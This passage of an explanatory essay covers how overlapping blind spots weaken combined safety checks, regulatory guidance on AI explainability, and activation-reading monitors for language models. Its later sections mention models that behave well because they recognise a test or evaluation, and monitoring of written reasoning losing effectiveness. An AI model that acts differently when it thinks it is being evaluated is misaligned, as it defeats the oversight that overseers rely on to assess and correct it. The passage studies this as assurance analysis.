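| Missed by both | 20 | 80 |

Each check has the same miss rate in both columns, so measuring the checks separately cannot show which column applies. Engineers who know only those rates can't safely claim a combined miss rate below 10%, because the review might miss everything that testing missed. To claim a lower rate, they have to show that the review catches faults that testing misses.

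Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 90 million hours. Without that assumption, the chance of a system failure in any one hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

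Two checks can miss the same faults because their programmers made the same mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini give another reason, which applies even if the teams never influence each other. Some problems are harder for everyone. Suppose a fifth of faults are hard to find, and each check misses half of the hard faults and none of the easy ones. Each check then misses 10% of all faults, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 1%. Instead, both miss a quarter of the hard faults (half of a half), which is 5% of all faults.

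A fault with a rare trigger is likely to be hard to find by either testing or reviewing explanations, because few of the inputs used for either will include the trigger. The two methods should be less likely to miss the same fault when a language model behaves well because it recognises a test, since its activations may still reveal that recognition.

Engineers can estimate the overlap by planting faults and applying both checks to each one. They might need to plant more than they expect, because only the faults that testing misses provide information about the overlap. If they plant 100, testing misses ten, and the review misses two of those ten, the best estimate is that the review misses 20% of the faults that testing misses. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so the share of all faults that get past both checks could be well under 1% or nearly 6%. Natural faults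 may also be harder to find than planted ones.

At very low failure rates, even this kind of experiment is impractical. Butler and Finelli describe two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. They concluded that experiments can refute the assumption of independence but can't establish it for systems that must be extremely reliable.

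### What rules and guidance ask for

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets separate requirements for explanation and accuracy in systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and safety components of water and power supplies. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the system's output, understand its limits and stop it, and mentions interpretation tools as an aid. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life but doesn't set a figure.

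The Act therefore requires an interpretable output but leaves the method open. Developers must meet this requirement (Article 13) and the accuracy requirement (Article 15) separately, so neither a good explanation nor high accuracy is enough on its own. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The original timetable applied these three articles to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so developers need to check which date applies to their product.

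Explainability is one of the four main parts of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) first guidance on machine learning, according to Brat's NASA talk *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*. The others are an analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the learning process and measures to reduce the remaining risk. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the section of the Act that contains Articles 13 to 15. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Such proposals are not binding until EASA adopts them.

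In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA distinguishes explainability, which covers what users, organisations and authorities need in order to understand a system, from assurance, which covers evidence that the system works safely and reliably in its declared conditions. The agency wants the two considered together, so applicants should expect to provide explanations as well as test results. Goglio, Zarouchas and Arias Chao cite this guidance in *Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Prognostics Using Multimodal Knowledge for RUL Prediction* as a reason to develop interpretable models that predict when aircraft parts will fail.

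In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for road vehicles. Carmakers who follow it build an assurance argument for the AI in a vehicle, and explainability can be one of several kinds of evidence in that argument.

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is also voluntary. As Jia and colleagues describe it, the method lists the evidence to collect at each stage of a learned model's development and provides standard arguments that engineers can adapt. Ward's guidance from the same university calls interpretability "one way" to provide assurance. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument for projects that need to show that a model is interpretable enough for its purpose. York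 thus treats explanation as evidence and requires it only where a particular project needs it.

### Monitors that read activations

Developers of large language models have begun to publish arguments that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument with eight main claims about the risk from misaligned models. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour.

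The report expresses these likelihoods in words rather than as failure rates, which seems right given how little testing can establish. The supporting claims are also unlikely to be independent. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, which would make both the current assessment and the experience with earlier models less reassuring than they appear.

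No assessment before release will find everything, so developers also monitor models in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work. Some of the most useful techniques could also become less effective as AI develops, and this is already happening with the monitoring of models' written reasoning.

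Anthropic's interpretability team set out its new priorities the next day. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research into how models think and generalise. Part of the reason is that recent incidents have increased the need for investigations and clear public accounts of what went wrong. Tools that translate activations into text now support Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
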